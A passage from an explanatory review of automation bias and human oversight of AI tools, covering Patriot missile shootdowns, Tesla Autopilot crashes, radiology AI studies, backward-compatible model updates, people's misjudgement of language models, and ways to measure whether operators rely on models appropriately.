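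By this count the AI did slightly more harm than good, but on average the experts' estimates were two to three percentage points closer to the truth with it. Some of the 38 might have crossed the 25% line anyway, because an expert's estimates can vary from one occasion to the next, and nobody repeated the task without AI to measure this variation.

Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. There were 19 of these reversals with the countdown and 19 without, but the average error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 percentage points under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues had too few cases to test this difference statistically. Across all the images, experts moved significantly closer to the AI's estimate when time was short.

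General instruction about AI may not be enough to stop operators from accepting wrong outputs. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians who had taken a course in AI literacy. Every participant had taken the course, so the results do not show whether it helped. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* reports a pilot study of mammography in which four groups received different messages meant to shape their attitude to AI. The groups' decisions did not differ significantly.

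A little knowledge of AI may even increase automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public in an imagined scenario, and the study compared different people instead of following the same people as they learned. The result is still a reason to test operators after a short introductory course instead of assuming that the course made them more careful.

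Evidence also suggests that laboratory studies exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four tested specialists on tasks suited to their work, whereas many of the nine paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake. A good model can still help operators who accept some of its wrong outputs. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual double reading, and had 44% less reading to do.

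### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot air and missile defence battery detected a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot had no learned component and classified objects by written criteria such as speed and flight path. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar, were so broad that it classified the descending Tornado as one. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

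The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the battery lacked the codes for one type of query and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery also had no link to its headquarters, because the communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had completed their training, but it had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

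Ten days later another Patriot unit killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, after the system displayed his F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers without intending to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, so it launched.

In automatic mode, a Patriot fires unless somebody stops it. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, wrote in 2006 that operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, that the displays were confusing and often wrong, and that the operators lacked training for so complex a system. To stop a mistaken launch, an operator would have to notice the track, suspect the classification and find evidence against it within those ten seconds. Her screen shows the same wrong classification, and she cannot see the target directly.

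The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That training made sense for heavy missile attacks, but in this war the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Several batteries could see the same aircraft, so there were many more chances for error than sorties. The board recommended giving operators more control over the system's major actions and improving the identification of friendly aircraft.

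### Tesla Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot uses learned components to steer the car and keep its distance from others, and requires the driver to supervise. On 23 March 2018 Walter Huang, a software engineer, was driving to work in Mountain View, California, when Autopilot steered his car out of its lane and into a barrier, killing him. He had told his family that the car had steered towards that barrier before, so he already knew where the error occurred more precisely than a manual could have told him. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2020 that he had relied too heavily on Autopilot and was probably distracted by a game on his phone.

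Tesla's Autopilot monitored drivers' attention mainly by sensing slight turns of the steering wheel, which show little about where the driver is looking. In a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds in the 37 minutes Autopilot was on. The US National Transportation Safety Board said in 2017 that sensing wheel movement was a poor way to monitor attention.

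The method also annoys attentive drivers. Tesla owners interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* complained of warnings to hold the wheel when they were already holding it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety recorded 14 people using Autopilot for a month and counted 3,858 warnings in about 12,000 miles. About half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. Drivers who get many false warnings can learn to silence them by nudging the wheel instead of paying more attention.

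In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars in the United States after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found that Autopilot's safeguards might not prevent misuse. A software update added more prominent warnings and extra checks on drivers' attention. The agency closed its investigation in April 2024 and reported that in 59 crashes it examined, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact. It also described a gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what Autopilot could do. It opened a new investigation into whether the recall was sufficient, because crashes had continued after the update.

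Juries have divided the blame differently. In 2023 two California juries decided in Tesla's favour. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ruled on a 2019 crash in which George McGee had reached for a dropped phone while Autopilot was on. His car ran through a junction, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much. The jury held him two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, arguing that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's controls. The verdict does not settle whether better monitoring would have prevented the crash.

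### Judging first and giving reasons

An operator who records her own judgement before the output appears has something to compare it with. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with immediately showing a suggestion and explanation, but did not eliminate it. The designs that reduced it most received the worst ratings. People who generally enjoy hard thinking benefited most from the designs.

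Operators who judge a case before seeing a model's output can still be falsely reassured by it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms and then saw an AI's assessment. When they changed a rating, the AI having flagged something they had overlooked was about as common a reason as trusting the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

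The main drawback is the extra time. If a radiologist has to judge every mammogram in full before seeing the output, much of the 44% saving in the Swedish trial may disappear. A hospital could apply the rule only to the kinds of cases where the model is known to make errors. For example, the nurse would have to record her own finding before seeing the output when the patient is a child.

Another approach is to make operators explain their decisions. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave 129 students eight AI suggestions for revising a proposal they had written. Four were sound and four were deliberately flawed, for instance by citing invented research. Every student saw a notice that AI content can include mistakes. Half accepted or rejected each suggestion, and the other half also had to write a short reason for each decision.

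Students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% among the others, or about one fewer per student on average. They also accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions, 86% compared with 81%, so they had not just become more suspicious. Excluding students who accepted everything, those who gave reasons took a median of about five minutes to make all eight decisions, compared with about two minutes for the others, or 22 seconds more per suggestion. For a nurse with 40 outputs in a shift, this would add about 15 minutes.

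The written reasons were often uninformative. Many students who accepted flawed suggestions wrote no more than "worth adding" or "it's reasonable", and some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same short phrase. Tao and colleagues ran their test in one class session, and operators who have to give reasons every day might soon start reusing stock phrases. A field for what the operator found when she pressed on the wrist would be harder to fill in without examining it.

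It also matters whether accepting, rejecting or both take extra work. The students had to justify both, while the people checking greenhouse gas figures had extra work only when they rejected a figure, and they rejected fewer. Many workplaces unintentionally add work only to rejection by requiring anyone who overrules the machine to fill out a form or call a supervisor. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the outputs and another correct those the first group rejects.

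### Planting errors and watching the operator

Airports insert pictures of imaginary weapons into X-rays of real luggage, so that screeners see more weapons than passengers carry. An organisation could plant wrong outputs among real ones in the same way. If a model is wrong on four of 200 outputs a day, six planted errors would raise the rate from 2% to about 5%. Operators would also get feedback that the work often lacks, and the organisation could estimate what share of real errors they catch. An operator who finds 24 of 30 planted errors in a week has a detection rate of 80%, though with so few errors the true rate could be between about 63% and 90%.

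Beck and colleagues propose testing planted errors in future experiments on AI suggestions, so the evidence for them comes mainly from research on visual search. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback reduced later misses when targets were rare. Much of the effect came from people becoming more willing to report a target, which also produces more false alarms. Planted errors have to resemble real ones, or operators will learn to tell them apart. The software must also withdraw each planted error before it affects a patient, and staff should know about the practice in advance, since a secret test could make them distrust every output.

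Cameras that track a driver's eyes avoid some faults of Autopilot's steering-wheel sensor, and the Volvo experiments suggest that gaze-based reminders prevent sleep and long glances away. But a camera can't show whether a driver who is looking at a rubbish bag expects the car to brake for it. Monitoring therefore helps operators who have stopped looking much more than those who are looking but waiting for the system to act.

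### Practising without the machine

Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand now and then to maintain their skills, according to *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* in The Straits Times. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their handling of the controls was mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without the map display. Unaided practice should therefore include judgement as well as hand movements. A radiologist, for example, would reach a diagnosis without the model and then learn whether it was right.

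Doctors who practise working without AI on real patients may miss disease that the AI would have helped them find. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a randomised trial in which AI help during colonoscopy raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. If doctors worked without AI on one patient in ten, the overall detection rate would fall by about 1.4 percentage points, and the patients examined without it would bear the whole loss. Practising on recorded cases avoids this but takes staff time. Practice may be unnecessary where operators will never have to work without the machine, but few hospitals can promise that the software will always be running and always be right.

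### Removing a check that nobody can perform

Some supervising roles leave too little time or evidence for any of these remedies to work. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a 2023 simulator study, concluded that drivers are generally unsuited to monitoring partial automation if they have to recognise malfunctions by themselves. Victor and colleagues similarly argue that designers should either build automation that does not depend on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is in charge and has to share control throughout.

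Keeping a check that operators cannot carry out can also put the blame on the wrong people. Dratsch suggests, according to the Radiological Society of North America, that automation bias decreases when users feel accountable for their own decisions. This is reasonable for a radiologist who has the image and time to study it, but much less so for someone with a misleading screen and ten seconds to veto. Madeleine Clare Elish, cited in The Straits Times, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure of the whole system as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

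Simply removing the person would often make things worse. In the Volvo experiments, 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the obstacle, and without them the car would have hit it every time. Designers have to replace the human check with something that works, such as automatic braking that detects objects on the road, or a computer that lets the person drive and intervenes only when they are distracted. For a weapon, commanders can restrict in advance where and when it may fire automatically.

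Changes of this kind can be modest. At the recycling plant, a worker at the start of the belt could remove every toy and shoe before the waste reaches the camera. This would require some labour and a second bin, but the sorter would no longer have to remember, at the end of a long shift, which objects the system is likely to miss.

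## What happens to an operator's understanding when the model changes or has no fixed task?

Suppose the supplier installs new software in the recycling plant's camera. The new version finds batteries in toys, which the old one usually missed, but misses batteries in electric toothbrushes, which the old one always marked. The limits sheet is now out of date, and so is much of what the sorter learned at the belt. She still removes every toy, and she lets unmarked toothbrushes pass because that was safe for a year.

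### When a more accurate model makes the pair worse

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose software predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. The software is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these errors, so she may make the wrong decision for some of those patients.

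Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score, *C*, as the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. If the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one on 88, *C* can be anywhere from 0.85 to 1, depending on how many of the new model's 12 errors are on cases the old model got right.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
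| Old model wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The score is 70/80 = 0.875, and ten of the new model's 12 errors fall on cases where the operator had learned to trust the model. Suppose she knew exactly which cases the old model got wrong, so she accepted its 80 right outputs and judged the other 20 cases herself, getting 16 right. Together they were right on 80 + 16 = 96 cases. If she keeps the same habits after the update, they are right on 70 + 16 = 86, ten fewer than before and two fewer than the new model alone. She gains nothing from the 18 errors that the developers fixed, because she still judges those cases herself.

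In general, if the old model's accuracy is *a* and her accuracy on the cases she judges herself is *h*, the pair's accuracy just after the update is *Ca* + (1 − *a*)*h*. This formula does not include the new model's overall accuracy, so she benefits from the improvement only once she has relearned where the errors are. She could then accept 88 outputs and judge 12 cases herself, and at her usual success rate the pair would be right on about 98.

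If a supplier announces only that accuracy rose from 80% to 88%, the operator cannot tell what share of the cases the old model got right the new model also gets right. This share, the compatibility score, could be anything from 0.85 to 1. The score also counts every new error equally, although an error does little harm where the operator checks the output anyway. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define a "locally compatible" update, which introduces no new errors on the cases where a particular user trusts the model.

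An experiment tested the effect of updates with the assembly-line game in which workers learned when to accept recommendations from an AI called Marvin. Each worker judged 150 objects, and halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some workers, Marvin now erred on only some of the objects it used to get wrong, for example small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right. The first group earned more than they would have without an update, while the second earned less, even though Marvin had become more accurate.

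The game's payments help explain this. An accepted output that turned from right to wrong cost the worker 20 cents (4 in lost earnings and a 16-cent penalty). An output that turned from wrong to right earned her only 4 cents, and only if she noticed that she could now accept it. So it took five such improvements to make up for one new error.

Performance recovered as workers learned the new error region. But they saw the result of every decision immediately, while the doctor might wait 30 days to find out whether a patient came back.

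### Training a new version to keep the old successes

Ordinary retraining does little to preserve a model's correct outputs. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 cases and then on 5,000. The AUC rose in all six comparisons, but the compatibility score, which is the share of the old model's correct outputs that the new model also gets right, ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Few product updates involve such a large increase in data, so these scores may be unusually low.

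Training normally adjusts a model to reduce its loss. For one case, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the right answer, so a lower probability means a larger loss. Bansal and colleagues multiply this loss by (1 + λ) for every case the old model got right. With λ = 1, if the new model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3, the loss is about 1.2 if the old model got the case wrong and 2.4 if it got it right. Training therefore gives more weight to avoiding errors where operators may have learned to trust the model.

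Developers choose λ, and higher values make updates more compatible. In all three domains, the first gains in compatibility reduced performance only slightly, but later gains reduced it more. Training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities worked less well, because the old model was less accurate and its confidence was badly calibrated. These tests used only data, without operators, so they do not show how much operators would benefit.

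*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by adapting the penalty to each user, since an error matters most to people who have relied on the model for that kind of case. In one test, categories such as "husband" and "unmarried" stood in for users. Average results for eight versions of the method ranged from a 6% loss to a 10% improvement, and results varied widely between users. Personalisation would leave colleagues with different models, so they could no longer share one limits sheet.

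### Telling operators what has changed

Few updates will be perfectly compatible, so operators need to know about the new errors. Bansal and colleagues argue that retraining people after each update is difficult because updates may be frequent, they can change the error region in many places at once, and often nobody can summarise the changes in terms a person would understand.

Evidence on change notices is thin and mostly concerns trust. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) reports that Zhang and colleagues found people often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse, and that Pareek and colleagues found simply announcing an update can help restore trust after failures. A notice that reads only "we have updated the model" may therefore restore unwarranted trust if the new version is no better on the cases that went wrong.

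To write a more useful notice, a supplier can run both versions on the same cases. When there are only two labels, the versions disagree exactly where one is right and the other wrong. In the example above, they disagree on 10 + 18 = 28 of the 100 cases. A radiologist who checks those 28 will find all ten new errors without looking at the other 72. If most of the new errors involve wrists with metal plates, the notice could read: "From Monday, the software is better on children but often misses fractures near metal plates. Ask for a second reading if the patient has a plate."

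The same comparison can be the first stage of a gradual release. The hospital runs the new version in the background while nurses still see the old version's outputs. One department then starts using the new version, and the hospital keeps the old one ready in case it has to switch back. The background stage needs to be long enough to reveal rare problems. Gradual release is a sensible precaution, but there is little direct evidence of how it affects operators' decisions.

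The doctor can also use the 28 disagreements for refresher training before the switch. The outcomes of these old cases are already known, so she gets feedback immediately instead of waiting a month. As in a first course, she should practise on mixed cases, with the ten new errors, some of the 18 improvements and some unchanged cases.

### Systems that keep learning during use

Periodic updates happen on known dates, so developers can compare versions and the hospital can send a notice, but a system that keeps learning during use may change from one shift to the next.

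Mennatallah El-Assady, one of the experts Puscas interviewed, described the operator's mental model, the facts on the ground and the AI model as three "moving parts" in such systems. At the freight yard, for example, the guard gradually learns that the classifier misses people in the dark. Then snow makes the yard brighter at night. Meanwhile, the classifier has learned from her corrections and become better on dark pictures but worse on snowy ones. When she notices more mistakes, she cannot easily tell whether the yard has changed, the classifier has changed, or she has started checking more carefully.

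Puscas describes co-adaptive guidance, in which the interface shows how the system is learning and adapts to the operator's feedback. It could display "I need input" or "I do not know" when the operator should step in. The system would also build a model of its user, so that it could detect contradictory signals and stop if somebody else suddenly took over. This is a proposal, and Puscas reports no trial of it. It also gives operators more to understand, since someone starting a shift may find an interface adapted to a colleague.

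Changes too small to prompt a notice to operators can add up. If a system learns every night and 99% of its correct outputs stay correct each time, only about 74% of the original correct outputs will have stayed correct throughout 30 nights, assuming the losses are independent. Developers can avoid this problem by letting the system learn in the background and releasing the changes in batches, which they can test like any other update. The system then adapts more slowly, which may be unacceptable if conditions change within hours.

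### One assistant, many tasks

The wrist software at least has a single task and a list of conditions that its developers tested. A language model may summarise a doctor's notes and also help write computer code, and no list of operating conditions could cover every request. Users decide what to ask, usually after seeing a few of its answers to other questions.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses the term "human generalization function" for the way people infer from some of a model's answers what else it can do. The paper illustrates the function's importance with two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees the second model solve hard calculus problems may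 trust it with all mathematics. If she asks it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, it will answer 67% correctly. The first model will answer 100% correctly, because she uses it only for arithmetic. The second model is at least as good on every question, but she gets a higher share of wrong answers from it because she misjudges where it works.

Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalise from a language model's answer to one question to its performance on another. They collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and literature to reasoning puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, they kept their original estimate. When they did change it, the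 changes followed patterns that a small language model could learn to predict.

Vafa and colleagues used these predictions to work out which questions people would give to various models. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes did little harm, but when mistakes were serious, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people would choose for them. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, a careful user asks only when she thinks the model has more than a 90% chance of being right. People became overconfident in large models after a short interaction, so they would have asked questions that the models got wrong. However, these choices were predicted, and Vafa and colleagues did not observe people using the models for high-stakes work.

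In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 participants use a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. Each participant did ten rounds of each task, in random order, and saw the correct answer after every round. Each additional ten points in people's estimates of the assistant's accuracy at the end of one task went with three to four additional points in their starting estimates for the next. Some carry-over is reasonable, since a good result on one task is often weak evidence of ability on another, but in this study the assistant's accuracies on the three tasks were unrelated.

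People also learned slowly within each task. Biswas and colleagues compared people's estimates with Bayes' rule, which gives the amount a belief should change after new evidence. Suppose someone thinks the assistant is right 70% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had seen nine answers. After a wrong answer, her estimate should fall by 70/(9 + 1) = 7 percentage points. On average, people's estimates moved about half as far as the rule required. An operator who switches between tasks may therefore start each one with the wrong expectation and move on before fully correcting it.

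### Uneven ability in real work

People who know their own job well can still misjudge which parts of it a model can do. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports an experiment with 758 management consultants, some of whom used GPT-4. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary of a model's abilities, where two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides. On 18 tasks within that boundary, such as developing ideas for a new product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better solutions than those without it.

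Other consultants worked on a business problem that the researchers had chosen because it lay outside the boundary.

| | Correct answers | Average time | Rated coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Consultants with GPT-4 were wrong more often, but their answers were more coherent, so a manager who judged the answers by how well they read would have preferred their work. The overview, a short introduction to writing instructions for the model, did not help them recognise that the task was unsuitable. The 11-point gap between the two groups with GPT-4 could be due to chance. The researchers picked a task on which the model would fail, so the experiment does not show how common such tasks are.

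Knowing how a language model works may not help people notice its mistakes. In *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026), 48 people were asked to write a cover letter with an assistant that suggested sentences, some with deliberate spelling or grammatical errors. One group watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other group's video also explained how it works. The second group understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors.

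Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system made people trust it too much. The evidence for this is weak, because the study was small and a pilot with eight people had the opposite result. In the pilot, errors appeared in 22% of the suggestions accepted by people who had learned only how to use the assistant, and in 11% of those accepted by the others. Even so, the main experiment doesn't support the expectation that explaining how the assistant works would improve people's checking, and a writer who understands language models still has to read a sentence to catch a misspelt word in it.

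### Findings nobody asked for

An answer can be correct and still leave out the most important thing. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 short radiology scenarios. Each described a lung nodule, a small growth that may need follow-up, and something more urgent, such as a collapsed lung pressing on the heart. Four models received three different instructions for each scenario. When asked to report all clinically significant findings, they almost always mentioned the urgent one. The table shows how often they mentioned it when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule.

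| Model | Urgent finding mentioned |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% |

When the models were told to report only the nodule, none of their answers included the urgent finding. That is less surprising, since the instruction excluded other findings. The request for a detailed work-up didn't exclude them, and a doctor might easily phrase a question that way. The effect was weaker in a set of driving scenarios, where the hazards were more obvious.

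People make similar omissions. Shin cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists searching a scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla added to it. But a doctor who asks a colleague about a nodule probably expects to hear about a collapsed lung as well, and if she expects the same of the model, she may assume there is no other problem when it mentions none. The omission is also hard to describe as an error region, because the model's answer about the same scan can be safe or unsafe depending on the question. For a language model, the operating conditions therefore have to include the wording of the request.

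In a test of 24 scenarios, Shin added a separate, open-ended request for anything important, and the second answer included every finding that the first had left out. This is promising, but the test was small and used artificial cases, other language models judged most of the answers, and the study is a preprint by a single researcher. A second answer also takes time to read. Hospitals that restrict a model to a few approved questions so that they can test it properly need such a check most, because narrow questions produce the omissions.

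### Which limits have newer models overtaken?

Many published limits of language models are already out of date. The consultants used GPT-4 in June 2023, but the study did not appear in a journal until March 2026 (Harvard Business School, 2026). Its 71% figure is weak evidence of how a current model would do on the same business problem. Vafa and colleagues' findings about GPT-4 are similarly old.

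*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists several human advantages that disappeared within a year or two. In late 2023, experts correctly answered 65% of the graduate-level science questions in the GPQA test and the best model answered 39%, but models overtook the experts about a year later. In 2025, a model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The paper also counts solving unfamiliar puzzles as a human strength, partly because leading models scored under 5% on the ARC-AGI-2 test when it came out in 2025. Newer models have since scored higher.

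AI performance is still uneven. In one comparison, AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours for a research task, but the experts scored twice as high when both had 32 hours. These results are also going out of date, because the length of software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. An operator who learned in 2023 that language models are bad at mathematics may now reject correct answers, so outdated knowledge can cause underreliance as well as overreliance.

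Failures will probably remain hard to predict, although the evidence from current models is limited. The seven models Shin tested ranged from almost never omitting urgent findings to always omitting them, and larger models did not consistently do better. One leading model reported the dangers reliably, so the omissions are not inevitable, but a buyer could not have identified that model by its size. Biswas and colleagues scripted their assistant's answers, so their results do not depend on any real model's ability. Better models would make fewer mistakes, but people might not learn any faster where the remaining ones occur. A hospital that switches to a new language model should therefore rerun its own test questions, including some in which the danger is not the subject of the question, before it tells staff what the model can do.

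## How can one test whether operators understand a model, and does the pair perform better?

A hospital that has tested a new model and briefed its staff still doesn't know whether the briefing worked. It can check in several ways, but each can miss something important. The easiest is a questionnaire about how well staff understand the model and how much they trust it. Researchers also ask people to predict the model's outputs, record which outputs they accept, and compare the joint performance of person and model with how each performs alone.

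| Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Stated trust or satisfaction | The operator may like and trust a system whose errors she does not catch. |
| Predicting the model's output on new cases | She may know what the output will be but not whether it is right, or may not use this knowledge at work. |
| Acceptance of right and wrong outputs, counted separately | She might have made the same mistake without the model. |
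| Joint performance against the better of person and model alone | The pair may do well because she accepts everything, or badly because she cannot judge the cases she rightly doubts. |

### Why opinions and predictions can mislead

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared these measures using photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of a meal's nutrients, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its answer either with four photographs of supposedly similar meals or with a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

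In the first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. They were right 64% of the time whether the explanation listed ingredients or showed photographs of similar meals, and 62% said they would prefer the AI that showed photographs. In the second experiment, 102 other people judged the meals themselves. Of the 65 who saw explanations, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65% trusted it more. But when the AI was wrong, people were right 48% of the time with the lists and 63% with the photographs, so choosing the interface by user preference would have favored the one that helped people less with the AI's errors.

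The photographs made some of the AI's mistakes easy to see. When it mistook churros with chocolate sauce for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, the "similar meals" it showed were plates of fries. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who have to predict an AI's answer must study the explanation, whereas people making their own decisions can skip it. Talking may also change how carefully people think. When 11 people made their own decisions while describing their thoughts aloud, eight preferred the photographs, as most people had in the prediction task. A supervisor who asks an operator to talk through her decisions may therefore see her check the AI more carefully than usual.

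A prediction test is more useful if operators have to predict whether the model's output will be right. A nurse who wrongly expects the wrist software to be reliable on children needs more training. But a correct answer does not mean she will act on it at work, as the crashes on Volvo's test track showed.

### Did the model change the operator's mind?

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how 22 experiments measured appropriate reliance and finds little agreement among them. About half used only the operator's final decision. Another ten also used her judgement before she saw the model's output, which shows whether the output changed her mind.

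Suppose the nurse who accepted 12 of the model's 15 wrong outputs and rejected 5 of its 85 right ones had also written down her own opinion before seeing each output.

| Her first judgement | Model's output | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 65 | 65 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 6 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 9 | 0 |

Her overreliance is 80%, but in nine of those 12 cases she had made the same mistake before seeing the output, and she gave up a right answer in only three. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two measures that leave out cases where person and model agreed from the start. Relative AI reliance is the share of her initial mistakes that she corrected when the model was right, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Relative self-reliance is the share of her initially right answers that she kept when the model was wrong, here 3 of 6, or 50%.

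*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares the operator with someone who uses the same information as well as possible. It measures reliance as the share of disagreements in which the operator follows the model. The nurse followed it in 18 of 26. Suppose all six patients on whom she was right and the model wrong were children, and the patients in the other 20 disagreements were adults. The best policy would be to follow the model on the adults and her own judgement on the children, which would give 91 right answers instead of her 83.

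By this definition she relied on the model too little, because she followed it 18 times instead of 20, even though the ordinary count gives an overreliance of 80%. Somebody who followed the model 18 times but chose the cases perfectly would get 89 right. She therefore got two fewer cases right because she followed the model too seldom, and six fewer because she followed it on the wrong patients. Telling her to trust the model more, or to trust it less, would do little good, because she needs to learn how it performs on children.

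These measures all require a first judgement, and asking for one can itself reduce overreliance. Twenty of the 22 experiments asked for one. If operators will not have to record a first judgement at work, the test should include a group that doesn't record one either.

### An acceptance test

Suppose the freight yard wants to know whether its lesson on low light works. A sound test could go like this:

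1. The company decides beforehand what counts as a pass, for example how many missed people the guards must catch and how many right outputs they may reject.
2. It recruits guards who do the job. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online workers, and seven experiments used a simulated AI.
3. It assigns the guards at random to the lesson or the usual briefing. Other guards judge the same pictures without the classifier, and the company also scores the classifier alone.
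4. Everyone works a simulated shift with the usual error rate, number of screens and interruptions.
5. The pictures include dark ones, which the lesson covered, and examples of another known weakness that it left out. A random selection of recent pictures from the yard may contain failures that nobody has described yet.
6. The guards repeat the test a month or two later with new pictures.

The weakness left out of the lesson matters because guards who have learned to be careful with the model's output in the dark may be less careful with it in daylight. Cabrera and colleagues found that people relied on an AI more when they saw a case without a description of a weakness.

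The later test should check both what people remember and whether the interface still helps. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check facts in a language model's answers. When a fact-checking AI had low confidence about a sentence, people were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time when they saw the AI's search results and selected quotations. In a later round, after the pool of participants had gained practice, this help made no significant difference. Also showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than no help.

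Small tests can mislead. If the guards catch 16 of 20 errors, their detection rate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 56% to 94%, so they might miss nearly half of all errors or only one in 17. If they catch 160 of 200, the interval narrows to about 74% to 85%. Comparing groups takes even more data. If the trained guards catch 16 of 20 errors and the others catch 12 of 20, the difference could easily be due to chance. A test would need about 80 errors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. These figures assume that errors are independent, so the company should spread the errors over many guards instead of testing one guard for weeks.

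Collecting 200 errors is hard at a realistic error rate. If the classifier is wrong on 2% of pictures, it takes 10,000 pictures, or 50 simulated shifts of 200 pictures each. Adding more errors would shorten the test but make the guards look better than they are, because people miss a smaller share of errors when errors are common. One compromise is to add a short session with many errors. A guard who catches them there but misses them during the long shift knows what to look for, and needs help staying attentive rather than another lesson.

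### What do hundreds of experiments show?

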